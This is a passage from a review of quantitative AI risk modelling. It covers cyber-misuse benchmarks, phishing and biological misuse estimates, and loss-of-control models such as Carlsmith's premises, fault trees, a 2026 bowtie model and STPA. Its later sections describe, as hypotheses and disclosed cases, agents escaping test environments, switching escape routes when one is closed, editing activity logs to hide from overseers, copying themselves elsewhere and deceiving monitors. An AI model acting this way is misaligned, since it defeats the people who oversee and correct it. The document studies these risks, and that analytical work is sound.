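A benchmark is saturated once AI systems solve nearly all of its tasks. In October 2025, the best Cybench result the modellers used was 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI World reports that Anthropic called the benchmark saturated when it released Claude Opus 4.6, and that its later Claude Mythos Preview solved every task on the first attempt.

The Cybench part of the model has reached its highest level, so it gives the same estimates for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 (which Anthropic released in June 2026) and any stronger system. Experts made the highest-level estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest task they were shown, and a newer system may be far more capable. The estimates for these factors are therefore best read as lower bounds for such a system, and they will fall further short as AI improves.

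BountyBench could still distinguish between systems, but public results are sparse. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists ten AI agents but has results for only 28% of the agent-task combinations. This gap is serious because BountyBench influences the ransomware model more than Cybench does. With the most likely values in the earlier table, moving Cybench from its October 2025 level to the maximum raises the probability of success by about 3%. Moving BountyBench to the maximum as well raises it by another 23% and increases the number of criminal groups from 12 to 18. Until someone publishes newer scores, users of the network can spread the probability over several BountyBench levels and report the wider range that results.

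Replacing Cybench would require each expert to make 25 new estimates per round (five factors at five levels) for this model alone, and the replacement may soon be saturated too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes the same problem at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete reliably. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend.

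Other tests could take its place. Vals AI runs a benchmark that includes repairing software flaws. It accepts a repair only if the code compiles, the original demonstration of the flaw no longer triggers an error, and hidden checks match the maintainers' fix. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends environments with active defenders, which would also better match the conditions that risk models try to represent.

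Benchmarks would be easier to replace if the model had a hidden variable for capability between the benchmarks and the attack steps. Experts would estimate each step once for each level of capability, and a new benchmark would only need to be linked to the hidden variable. Murray and colleagues suggest hidden variables as a way to use several benchmarks for one factor. However, it would be hard to describe each level clearly enough for experts to picture it, as they can with specific tasks.

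Systems with similar scores can also pose different risks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The nine models would produce the same risk estimate for two such systems even if one developer restricted access much more tightly than the other.

### A network for phishing thresholds

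Jackson and colleagues begin their analysis of AI-enabled cyberattack with the decision that a risk estimate should support. AI companies publish thresholds at which they will add safeguards or hold back a system, and the researchers found that most are yes/no tests with vague terms such as "meaningful uplift". One exception is Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. The researchers propose replacing such tests with the probability that a risk has reached an intolerable level, calculated with a Bayesian network.

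The analysis uses phishing as its example. It covers how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI can select and study targets, how much of a campaign AI can automate, and how many messages attackers send. It also covers defences such as email filters and staff training. The illustrated network ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email.

Including defences in a model can reverse its conclusion. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in fully automated, personalised phishing emails, compared with 12% for traditional ones. Out of 1,000 emails, that is 540 clicks instead of 120. In the same study, a language model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If every company used such a detector, only about 28 of the 1,000 AI-written emails would get through, producing about 15 clicks, fewer than the 120 from unfiltered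 traditional emails. The real number would be higher because attackers would adapt their emails to avoid detection. But a model that holds defences fixed can't represent the possibility that phishing becomes less successful.

The phishing network has a causal structure but no complete set of probabilities. Jackson and colleagues conclude that no standard method yet exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities, and the click rates show why. If the final variable had four parents with three levels each, its probability table would have 81 rows. The two click rates could inform at most two of those rows, and only after someone decided which levels of filtering and training the study's participants represented. The study also measured clicks, while the network's final variable is whether the recipient opens an email.

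Figures on attack volume are also hard to use. An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, but those totals don't show how much of the increase came from AI.

In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues suggest that different questions may need different models. A model for threshold decisions should be clearest near the threshold, while a model for choosing safeguards should represent the paths that the safeguards would block. The nine attack models are closer to the second kind, because they show which steps AI makes easier. However, they do not include defences, so a modeller would have to add these before comparing them.

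### Biological misuse

Comparable models of biological misuse are scarce. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes two sets of estimates from 2025, one by Righetti and one by Halstead and Righetti. Both are estimates of how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could produce a complex pathogen.

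These estimates use the result of an uplift study as their key risk indicator, so they need fewer assumptions than the cyber models about what a benchmark score means in practice. Researchers can also update them when someone runs such a study. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with language models succeeded slightly less often than those without, so the assumed 10-point rise did not occur for those participants and AI systems.

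The number of people who would attempt an attack is harder to estimate because there are so few cases. *A Methodology* notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the risk. If attacks occurred at an average rate of 0.15 a year, for example, the chance of going 20 years without one would be only 5%. That can rule out a baseline that is much too high, but it doesn't help estimate how much AI would raise the rate.

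## Models of misalignment and loss of control

A misuse model can start from attacks that people already carry out and estimate how much AI adds. Loss of control has no baseline without AI, so a modeller has to estimate the whole probability. Errors that would cancel when comparing risk with and without AI stay in the result, and nearly all the numbers come from judgement.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

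Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for a scenario in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, then uses its power to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
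- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

At this level the tree would need six conditional probabilities, while a full table with six yes/no parents has 64 rows. The lower layers list ways the conditions can come about. Many include a catch-all branch such as "other seed AI", which, like a leak, covers causes not listed separately.

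Barrett and Baum left out the probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They saved work on the structure by reusing parts of it. Their tree has three approaches to making an AI's goals safe, and each can fail in the same five ways, either before or during self-improvement, so one small module produces 30 bottom events. A modeller who gave all three approaches the same probabilities would need to estimate only 10 numbers.

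The tree also has gates labelled "AND/OR?" where researchers disagree about the logic. Suppose safety measures built in beforehand fail with probability 0.3, and measures taken during self-improvement fail independently with probability 0.3. If either set is enough to keep the goals safe, the probability of unsafe goals is 0.09. If both are necessary, it is 0.51. Someone who finds the two structures equally plausible would use 0.30. This requires one extra number, the probability assigned to each structure, and the gap between 0.09 and 0.51 shows how much the result depends on the logic.

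Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, then quantified a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel over whether people can judge an AI's values, whether they can build an AI with desirable values, and whether an AI might develop such values on its own. The estimated risk depended heavily on whose views were used. The dispute also affected which safeguard looked right, because how strictly to confine the AI depended on the balance between the first two of these questions.

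### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a chain of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The paper concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
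|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
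| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the resulting 5% highly unstable, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Small changes across the premises can produce a revision of this size. Adding ten percentage points to each premise's probability (capping the last at 100%) gives 13%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.6%.

The six numbers describe only one route to catastrophe. They exclude, for example, the case where safe systems are not much harder to build but a careless developer deploys an unsafe one anyway, because the third premise is then false. Carlsmith presents the argument as one worry among several, so his 5% estimate does not cover all catastrophic risk from AI.

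### Mapping the wider debate

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) covers more of the debate, but its model is much larger. It maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes the model's variables as key hypotheses and "cruxes", the points on which wider disagreements depend, and its outputs as the likelihoods of various failure scenarios.

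The map uses Carlsmith's argument as its "inside view", an estimate based on how the catastrophe would happen. It combines this with "outside views", such as estimates based on how often past technologies transformed society. If the inside view gives 5% and the outside view gives 20%, the combined estimate is 10% when the inside view gets two thirds of the weight and 15% when it gets one third. The choice of weight may affect the result more than many of the map's other probabilities.

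The project also separates disagreement between experts from uncertainty about the outcome. If half the experts say 1% and half say 39%, their average is 20%, the same as if they had all said 20%. But settling the dispute in the divided group could change the estimate a great deal, so it's worth finding out which premise they disagree about.

*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, estimates that turning one argument into a formal model by hand took 200 to 400 expert-hours. Meyer's *AMTAIR* automates the work with a language model, which extracts the variables and arrows from a text. The software then generates a question for each probability, and the language model takes the probabilities from the text where it gives them and infers the rest. *AMTAIR* turned Carlsmith's report into a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows, with more than 100 questions, in minutes.

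Many of the questions are redundant. A demonstration with three variables (rain, a sprinkler and wet grass) generates 18 different questions, although the network needs only 7 numbers. The software generates separate questions for the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't, as well as questions about overall probabilities that can be calculated from the tables.

The results also need checking. In the published excerpt of the Carlsmith network, the probability of disempowerment is 0.208, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.95 with disempowerment and zero without it. These figures imply a 20% probability of catastrophe, but the excerpt lists 5%. The 0.208 is Carlsmith's product for the first three premises, whereas the product for disempowerment is 0.054. In the demonstration, the overall probabilities for the sprinkler and the wet grass appear to be swapped.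 Software could catch both errors by recalculating every overall probability from the tables.

Meyer fills remaining gaps with the most uncertain value, 0.5 for a yes/no variable, and calls this conservative, but it is an extreme assumption for a rare event. If the probability of catastrophe without disempowerment were missing, setting it to 0.5 would put the overall risk near 50%.

Two people also extracted models by hand for comparison. Their models and the software's largely matched on the main causal chain but differed more on the probabilities. Meyer leaves systematic validation to future work, so for now the method is best for drafting a structure that experts can correct.

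### A smaller network with simulation

An entry for a 2022 forecasting prize instead uses a hand-built network of 11 yes/no variables. In this model, an AI system can cause a catastrophe only if someone builds it and it has the means, motive and opportunity, a structure borrowed from criminal trials.

With full tables, the network would need 73 numbers. Of these, 43 must be zero for logical reasons. For example, a system that nobody builds cannot cause a catastrophe. Rules that give several rows the same value reduce the remaining 30 to 22 separate judgements. A simulation draws the inputs from distributions 10,000 times for each year. The estimated probability of catastrophe is 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100.

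The network can represent reactions that Carlsmith's chain cannot, such as how developers respond to visible danger. It assigns an 80% probability that developers have an incentive to build and deploy a system if they can't see that it is dangerous, but only 1% if they can see that it has misaligned goals and could evade control. A user can therefore estimate the value of tools that make such dangers visible.

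But the result is low partly because of double counting. Carlsmith's first premise already covers whether advanced systems are both possible and affordable. The network assigns a probability of 65% to a workable design and 65% to affordable hardware, and treats them as independent, so both hold with probability 42%. Using the 65% once would raise the estimate by about half. The network also requires the system surrounding the AI to be vulnerable enough for a catastrophe, which it assigns a probability of only 20%.

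### The dispute over multi-step arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, calls a common form of this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. His colleague Nate Soares raised similar concerns in a review of Carlsmith's report.

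Part of the objection is that people may overlook what success at the earlier stages implies about the later ones, the error described under dependence between steps. They may also be reluctant to call any stage nearly certain. If six stages each have a true probability of 0.95, all six happen with probability 0.74, but someone who cautiously answers 0.8 each time gets 0.26. A chain also covers only one route to the outcome, although there may be others.

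Soares also argues that many things must go right to avoid catastrophe. If six successes are needed, each with probability 0.8 given the earlier ones, humanity has a 26% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the risk is 74%. Applying the same cautious estimates to the steps needed for safety, rather than those leading to catastrophe, therefore makes catastrophe look likely instead of unlikely.

Defenders of chains can reply that the arithmetic is correct if experts answer the conditional questions correctly. Carlsmith words each premise conditionally and includes an appendix on possible problems with multi-step arguments. A modeller can also ask about several premises at once. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises together imply a 10% probability that humanity loses power through this route, given strong incentives to deploy advanced systems. If an expert accepts all three numbers but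 gives 30% when asked for this probability directly, at least one answer is wrong, and the modeller can ask the expert which.

Chains can also overestimate risk, because omitting a necessary condition amounts to giving it a probability of 1. Suppose catastrophe also requires people to fail to respond to early warning incidents, and experts didn't consider this when answering the other questions. If that condition has a probability of 0.7, the estimate is 43% too high. Vague premises make such omissions hard to notice, because each reader can assume that a different premise covers the missing condition.

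The length of a chain therefore doesn't show whether its estimate is too high or too low. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to compare long and short versions of an argument, but it doesn't justify raising every low estimate. In the prize network, for instance, the repeated 65% is an identifiable error with a known direction, so a modeller can correct it without taking a side in the general dispute.

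### The 2026 bowtie model

A bowtie model joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right at one central event. In a bowtie model published in June 2026, that event is human loss of control over advanced AI, with an estimated probability of 12.8% by 2070 (90% interval: 11.3% to 14.4%).

On the left are six threats, including self-improvement, deception about goals and malicious misuse. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers that may fail. For deception, the starting probability is 0.20 and the barriers fail with probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, so this path contributes

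0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

The model adds the six paths together. It needs 23 probabilities for the left side, whereas a full table with 23 yes/no parents would have more than eight million rows.

Each probability has a lowest, most likely and highest value, such as 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30 for deception. The simulation draws every input independently from a triangular distribution over its range, 1,000 times. High draws then mostly cancel low ones. Recalculating the result from the published ranges shows how much this matters:

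| How the inputs vary | 90% interval for loss of control |
|---|---|
| Reported result | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| Independently, recalculated | about 11% to 15% |
| All high or all low together | about 6% to 23% |

Independent sampling therefore explains most of the reported interval's narrowness. The inputs are unlikely to be perfectly correlated, but they are hardly independent either. The model's sensitivity analysis also supports this explanation, since setting only the six starting probabilities to their lowest values gives 8.2% and to their highest gives 17.9%, both well outside the interval.

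The input ranges may also be too narrow. Each barrier's range extends ten percentage points either way, although many of the values are inferred from sources that give no such figure. The range for a restricted computing environment, for example, is based partly on accounts of role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. The result agrees with expert surveys, but this is weak support because some of the inputs came from those surveys.

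The 12.8% figure assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the total would be about 38%. Deception by an AI system could plausibly defeat training, monitoring and other alignment techniques at once, so the independence assumption deserves more scrutiny than the width of the interval.

On the right side, the model's expected severity if control is lost is reported as 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is presented as a sign that mitigation works in most scenarios. But the formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% probability of losing control, so the 1.85 is not evidence that losing control would be mild. Without that multiplication, the score is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together.

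### What makes loss of control harder to model

Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control has no historical analogues and near misses are poorly documented. There is also no shared catalogue of steps like MITRE ATT&CK for cyberattacks. Two groups may therefore divide the scenario into such different steps that they can't compare their probabilities, and neither has an outside list to check for missing steps.

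Feedback adds to the difficulty, since an incident may lead a company to spend more on safety, which affects the next year's risk. In the loss-of-control network from the earlier sections, a modeller could represent this by making each year's safety effort depend on the previous year's effort and on whether an incident occurred. That takes 12 numbers, and letting capability depend on the previous year's capability takes another 6. The other tables can stay the same every year, but only if AI progress doesn't change how well the safeguards work.

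Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based modelling as an alternative. It simulates many actors, such as AI systems, companies and regulators, and lets the feedback arise from their interactions. The modeller needs rules for how each actor behaves, and for future AI systems these may be as hard to justify as the entries in a probability table.

An AI system may also respond to the safeguards. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Suppose an agent tries only the most promising way out of its environment. A misconfiguration gives it a 0.30 chance of escaping, and a software flaw gives it a 0.20 chance. If the company corrects the misconfiguration, the agent switches to the flaw, and the probability of escape falls only to 0.20. A model that assumes the agent will still try the misconfiguration would wrongly predict no escapes.

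A modeller who expects the agent to adapt to a safeguard should add an arrow from the safeguard to the agent's choice of route. The modeller should also treat test results with care, because a monitor that catches 98% of harmful actions planted by researchers may catch a much smaller share from an agent that chooses when to act.

### Using system-theoretic methods for the structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding unsafe interactions rather than calculating how often components fail. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, the actions each can take, and the feedback each receives. For every action, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, take it, mistime it, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

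Applied to an employee who can pause an AI agent, the method raises these possibilities:

- The employee doesn't pause the agent while it is leaving its environment.
- The pause interrupts a security repair and leaves a system open.
- The pause comes after the agent has copied itself elsewhere.
- The employee lifts the pause before anyone has found the cause.

The analysts then ask how each could happen. The employee might not pause the agent because the activity log looks normal, and the log might look normal because the agent has edited it. In that case, no component has failed in the usual sense, since the employee followed the procedure and the log displayed its contents.

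The case for stopping there is that the analysis can already improve a design, and it handles feedback loops without requiring probabilities. Leveson is sceptical of assigning probabilities to software behaviour and human decisions. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety case for controlling an AI agent and found that the method could identify causes that less structured analysis might miss.

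However, a company with a limited budget has to choose between safeguards, and a list of unsafe interactions doesn't show which interactions matter most. The findings can supply the variables and arrows for a model that does. For example, the edited log shows that the invented loss-of-control network is missing an arrow from a containment breach to the quality of detection. Adding the breach as a parent of detection would double detection's original table from 162 numbers to 324. In the version with divorced parents, the modeller could connect the breach to "visibility" alone, which would add only 18 numbers.

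STPA can produce far more scenarios than experts could quantify, so a modeller would need to group similar ones and screen out those that barely affect the result. The analysis also depends on an accurate control diagram. If the analysts don't realise the agent can write to the log, for example, they may never ask what happens when it does.

Some events may not need a precise probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, Touzet and colleagues favour deterministic guarantees for categorically unacceptable events and probabilistic assessment for other risks. If a company can physically prevent an agent from reaching a critical system, verifying the barrier may be easier than estimating how often a weaker one would fail, though the guarantee covers only the routes that the barrier blocks.

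### Escapes from test environments

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and entered other systems. These cases show that the probability of a containment breach is above zero. Detailed enough reports can also show which weakness an agent used, whether monitoring detected the breach, and how people regained control. A modeller can then check whether the network contains that path.

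The cases are much weaker evidence of how often escapes happen unless developers also report the number of comparable runs. Ten escapes would be a rate of 0.1% in 10,000 runs, but 0.0001% in ten million. Even a known rate may not apply outside testing, where agents have different tasks, permissions and safeguards. Developers may also disclose only some escapes. They will probably fix the weakness involved in an escape, so the old rate may not apply to the repaired system.

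An escape is also weak evidence of an unintended goal, because an agent may escape simply to finish its assigned task. Suppose 5% of agents have such a goal, and those agents escape 40% of the time, compared with 20% for agents overall. An escape then raises the probability of an unintended goal only from 5% to 10%. To learn more, investigators would need to know what the agent did after it escaped.

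A few recoveries do not show that people would regain control after the next escape. If people regained control after each of three comparable escapes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure would still be 63%. A more capable agent might also do something after escaping that earlier agents could not.

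## Which technique suits which part of an AI risk model

A network usually needs more than one technique, because causes combine differently from one variable to another. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* recommends choosing a technique separately for each variable, but adds that precise criteria for the choice may be impossible to write without data on that variable. Jackson and colleagues likewise find no consensus on which kind of model suits which class of AI risk. But experts can usually say in a few words how a variable's causes work together, which is often enough to narrow the choice to one or two techniques.

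### Matching techniques to variables

The savings in the table are for the loss-of-control network, except that the row for necessary stages assumes a six-step attack and the row for layered safeguards assumes three similar safeguards.

| Part of the model | Technique | Numbers saved | Key assumption | Likely error in the risk estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative routes to one event | Leaky noisy-OR | 11 of 16 | Each cause acts alone and independently | Too low if causes reinforce each other, too high if they overlap | Ask for a row with two causes present |
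| Necessary stages | Chain rule | 57 of 63 | Experts allow for every earlier success | Too low if they judge each stage in isolation | Ask about several stages as one |
| Graded organisational factors | Ranked node | 157 of 162 | Strengths make up for weaknesses | Too low if one weakness is fatal | Ask for a row with one factor at its worst and the rest at their best |
| Graded factors whose extremes experts can describe | InterBeta | 154 of 162 | Every row lies between the worst and the best | Either way | Ask for a row from the middle |
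| Layered safeguards | Common-cause term | 5 of 7 | The shared cause disables every layer | Too high if it disables only some, too low if the term is too small | Run the cases one safeguard missed through the others |
| Combinations that rarely cause harm | Structural zeros with one leak | 8 of 12 | The merged rows are equally dangerous | Too low if a common combination is worse than the rest | Ask for the most common merged row |
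| Small table with a strong interaction | Full elicitation | 0 | None about how causes combine | Depends on the experts | Change one cause at a time |

A leaky noisy-OR suits the containment breach because a misconfiguration can let an agent out whether or not the software also has a flaw, and the leak term covers weaknesses that nobody listed. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the chain rule can give its probability from one conditional probability per stage. If the company also wants to know how a new defence at one stage would affect the attack, the modeller should add AI capability as a common parent of the stages.

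For detection and response, the choice between a ranked node and interpolation depends mainly on which questions experts can answer. Perkusich and colleagues recommend ranked nodes when the modeller can defend the function, the weights and the spread, and the weighted sum when experts can give probabilities for representative situations. For the same reason, InterBeta suits experts who can picture the best and worst companies. Perkusich and colleagues also warn that the resulting table needs checking even when the question format is familiar.

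The unintended goal variable has only nine rows in its probability table, and its two parents probably interact. Careful training may remove most unintended goals from a weak agent but leave many in an agent that can hide them. Interpolating between the best and worst rows would require five fewer numbers but could miss this interaction.

The same matches work for misuse. In a ransomware model, the steps form a chain, the techniques available at each step are alternative routes, and the quality of the target's defences is a graded factor. The cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* use a chain with OR gates, so adding leaks would require one more number per gate. Jackson and colleagues suggest that different teams could share components of their models. A breach table that one team had tested could then serve several scenarios, though any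 error in it would spread to all of them.

### The loss-of-control network with 43 numbers

The roots (8 numbers), the unintended goal (9) and the four causes of a breach (12) stay unchanged. A leaky noisy-OR cuts the breach table from 16 numbers to 5, and a ranked node cuts detection and response from 162 to 5. For the incident, experts give one number for each of the three levels of detection when an agent with an unintended goal has breached containment. A single small number covers the other nine rows, so the incident table needs 4 numbers instead of 12. Together, these changes reduce the total from 219 numbers to 43.

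To calculate a result, suppose that the three levels of each root are equally likely and that experts give these probabilities:

| | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Software flaw | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Excessive permissions | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Insider help | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Unintended goal, low safety effort | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
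| Unintended goal, medium safety effort | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Unintended goal, high safety effort | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The faults have the same link probabilities as before (0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05), with a leak of 0.02. The probability of a breach is then 0.09, 0.14 or 0.22, depending on capability. Detection keeps its earlier weights and standard deviation of 0.1. If an agent with an unintended goal gets out, an incident follows with probability 0.5 under poor detection, 0.3 under medium and 0.1 under good. In all other cases, the probability of an incident is 0.001.

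A highly capable agent at a company with low safety effort has an unintended goal with probability 0.20 and breaches containment with probability 0.22. Averaged over staffing and readiness, detection is poor with probability 0.50, medium with 0.49 and good with 0.01, so a breach by an agent with such a goal leads to an incident with probability 0.40. The product of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.40 is 0.018. Averaging this product over all nine combinations of capability and safety effort gives 0.00425, and the shared number adds 0.00099, which brings the probability of an incident to 0.0052.

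Multiplying the average probabilities instead would give only 0.0040, because the three probabilities rise together with capability.

The calculation also shows which probabilities need careful elicitation. Highly capable agents at companies with low safety effort account for 47% of the 0.00425 incident probability. Doubling their probability of an unintended goal, from 0.20 to 0.40, would raise the incident probability to 0.0072. Doubling the same probability for weak agents at careful companies, from 0.01 to 0.02, would add only 0.00002. Experts should therefore use the full elicitation procedure for the first probability and can estimate the second quickly.

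### Testing each rule on a held-out row

A held-out row is one that experts estimate directly, before seeing the calculated value, and that the modeller doesn't use to set the rule. The best rows to ask about are those where the rule is most likely to fail. Suppose the experts answer as follows:

| Held-out row | Rule gives | Experts say |
|---|---|---|
| Breach, with a misconfiguration and excessive permissions | 0.38 | 0.70 |
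| Poor detection, with low readiness and everything else at its best | under 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Incident after a breach by an agent without an unintended goal | 0.001 | 0.01 |

All three rules fail, but each can be corrected with one or two numbers. The modeller can add an extra link for the two faults together, which takes one number. The experts' row for low readiness, which has two free numbers, can replace all 27 rows in which readiness is low. The modeller can also assign a separate number to breaches by agents without an unintended goal.

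The network also lacks arrows from safety effort to the four faults, and adding them would take 24 numbers. Experts could instead give just two, one for how much low effort multiplies the probability of every fault and one for how much high effort does. Suppose low effort makes each fault 1.5 times as likely and high effort makes it half as likely. The average probability of each fault then stays the same, so nearly all of the change in the result comes from the dependence between the faults.

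| Change | Numbers in the network | Incident probability with this change alone | With all changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| Extra link for two faults | 44 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| Experts' row for low readiness | 46 | 0.0056 | 0.0064 |
| Separate number for breaches without the goal | 47 | 0.0065 | 0.0079 |
| Safety effort affects the faults | 49 | 0.0061 | 0.0093 |

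Six extra numbers raise the estimate by almost 80%. If the company must keep the probability below 0.006, as in the earlier example, the original network's estimate would meet that limit but the corrected network's would not. These invented answers all raise the estimate, but real ones could lower it. For example, experts might say that two faults together are no more dangerous than one.

The size of the gap in a row is a poor predictor of how much correcting it will change the incident probability. The detection rule was wrong by 90 percentage points, yet correcting it changed the probability least, because detection matters only in the 1.2% of cases where an agent has an unintended goal and gets out. The number for breaches without such a goal was wrong by less than one percentage point, but correcting it had a larger effect because those breaches occur in 14% of cases. A modeller should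 therefore put the experts' answer into the network and see how much the result changes.

Perkusich and colleagues describe a method for bounding such effects, based on work by Leonelli and Smith. It uses the largest distance between any two rows of a table. The rows of the original breach table run from 0.02 to 0.53, so the largest distance is 0.51. If the probabilities of the fault combinations are off by 0.10 in total, the breach probability can be off by at most 0.51 × 0.10 = 0.051.

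Passing the test on one row doesn't validate the other 80 rows of the detection table. Failing it on several rows is more informative. If noisy-OR's estimates were also far off for a second pair of faults, the modeller could drop the rule and elicit the whole breach table, which takes 11 more numbers than noisy-OR.

The closest published precedent is the comparison by Perkusich and colleagues, in which experts stated the result they expected in 15 scenarios. The comparison covered whole networks and checked only the most likely level, so it could have missed large errors in small probabilities. The study also recorded how closely each ranked node matched the rows that experts had supplied for fitting it. In the network for screen designs, the final variable had by far the worst fit, and the two methods disagreed most in that network. The researchers think the poor fit may have contributed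 to the disagreement, but they did not test this separately. They suggest trying the questions on a few representative tables before quantifying a whole network.

With four answers per number, two rounds and one minute per answer, the shorter version's 49 numbers take each expert about six and a half hours, compared with more than 29 hours for the full network. The actual saving may be smaller. Blomaard and colleagues point out that a weight or a variance may be harder to judge than a probability, and they recommend timing experts on each kind of question.

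### How much of the advice comes from other fields

No published study appears to have compared these techniques on a probability table from an AI risk model. The nearest use is in ordinary cybersecurity, where *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) uses a leaky noisy-OR to fill the tables of a network for small and medium-sized businesses. Its simulations closely reproduced the expected parameters for one variable, which checks the calculation but doesn't show that causes in real businesses combine as a leaky noisy-OR assumes.

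Noisy-OR has the most evidence supporting it, though most of this evidence concerns diagnosis. Blomaard and colleagues cite a network for the early detection of swine fever in pigs, where a leaky noisy-OR reduced the number of parameters from 470 to 348. The researchers cautiously concluded that the method was suitable for diagnosis. Forecasting a breach leaves less room for error, and an agent looking for a way out may combine weaknesses in ways that diseases don't. We are therefore partly inferring that noisy-OR suits the breach, and the row with two faults is the most important to test.

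Researchers have tested ranked nodes and interpolation in ecology, food security, software and human reliability. Human reliability is the closest of these to detection and response, because both concern how working conditions affect people's performance. In that field, Mkrtchyan and colleagues found that the methods had trouble with interactions between several factors, and nobody has shown which factors interact at AI companies.

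The other matches rest mostly on logical arguments. The chain rule is exact, but experts may not be able to picture an attack that has already succeeded at five stages. Nuclear records support common-cause terms for equipment, but the size of the term for AI monitors would be a judgement until developers test their monitors on the same cases. The advice to elicit the unintended goal in full and to merge nine rows of the incident table comes from the structure of this example, and no experiment directly supports it.

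Blomaard and colleagues suggest that a table calculated from a few careful answers might also be more accurate than one experts fill in completely, because experts who tire while filling in a long table give less thorough answers. Their tests couldn't show this because they treated the experts' complete tables as correct.

A better comparison may come from the plans described in *Structural Refinement* to build two networks for the same application, one with a full elicitation protocol and the other with a mixture of shortcuts. Researchers could do the same for AI risk on a small scale. The breach table has only 16 numbers, so one group of experts could fill it in completely while another gave only the five numbers that noisy-OR requires.

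### The case for a few broad estimates

A sceptic could reply that 49 uncertain numbers are no better than one direct estimate, which takes a few minutes and can account for routes the network leaves out.

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability is often the wrong thing to ask for, because most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance rather than chance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, because one face is known to have a star. The plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6, because the three hidden faces might have stars too. Someone who must give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the visible faces, which would hide how much they don't know.

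Lohn therefore proposes asking how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, and treating the remainder as ignorance. An expert who says 0.25 might mean that the evidence is 25% for and 75% against, or that it is 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with 99.6% unknown. A policymaker would want to respond differently to the two. Lohn accepts that ordinary probability often suits cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics and have causal chains that analysts can describe, so the objection applies more strongly to the loss-of-control network than to a model of ransomware.

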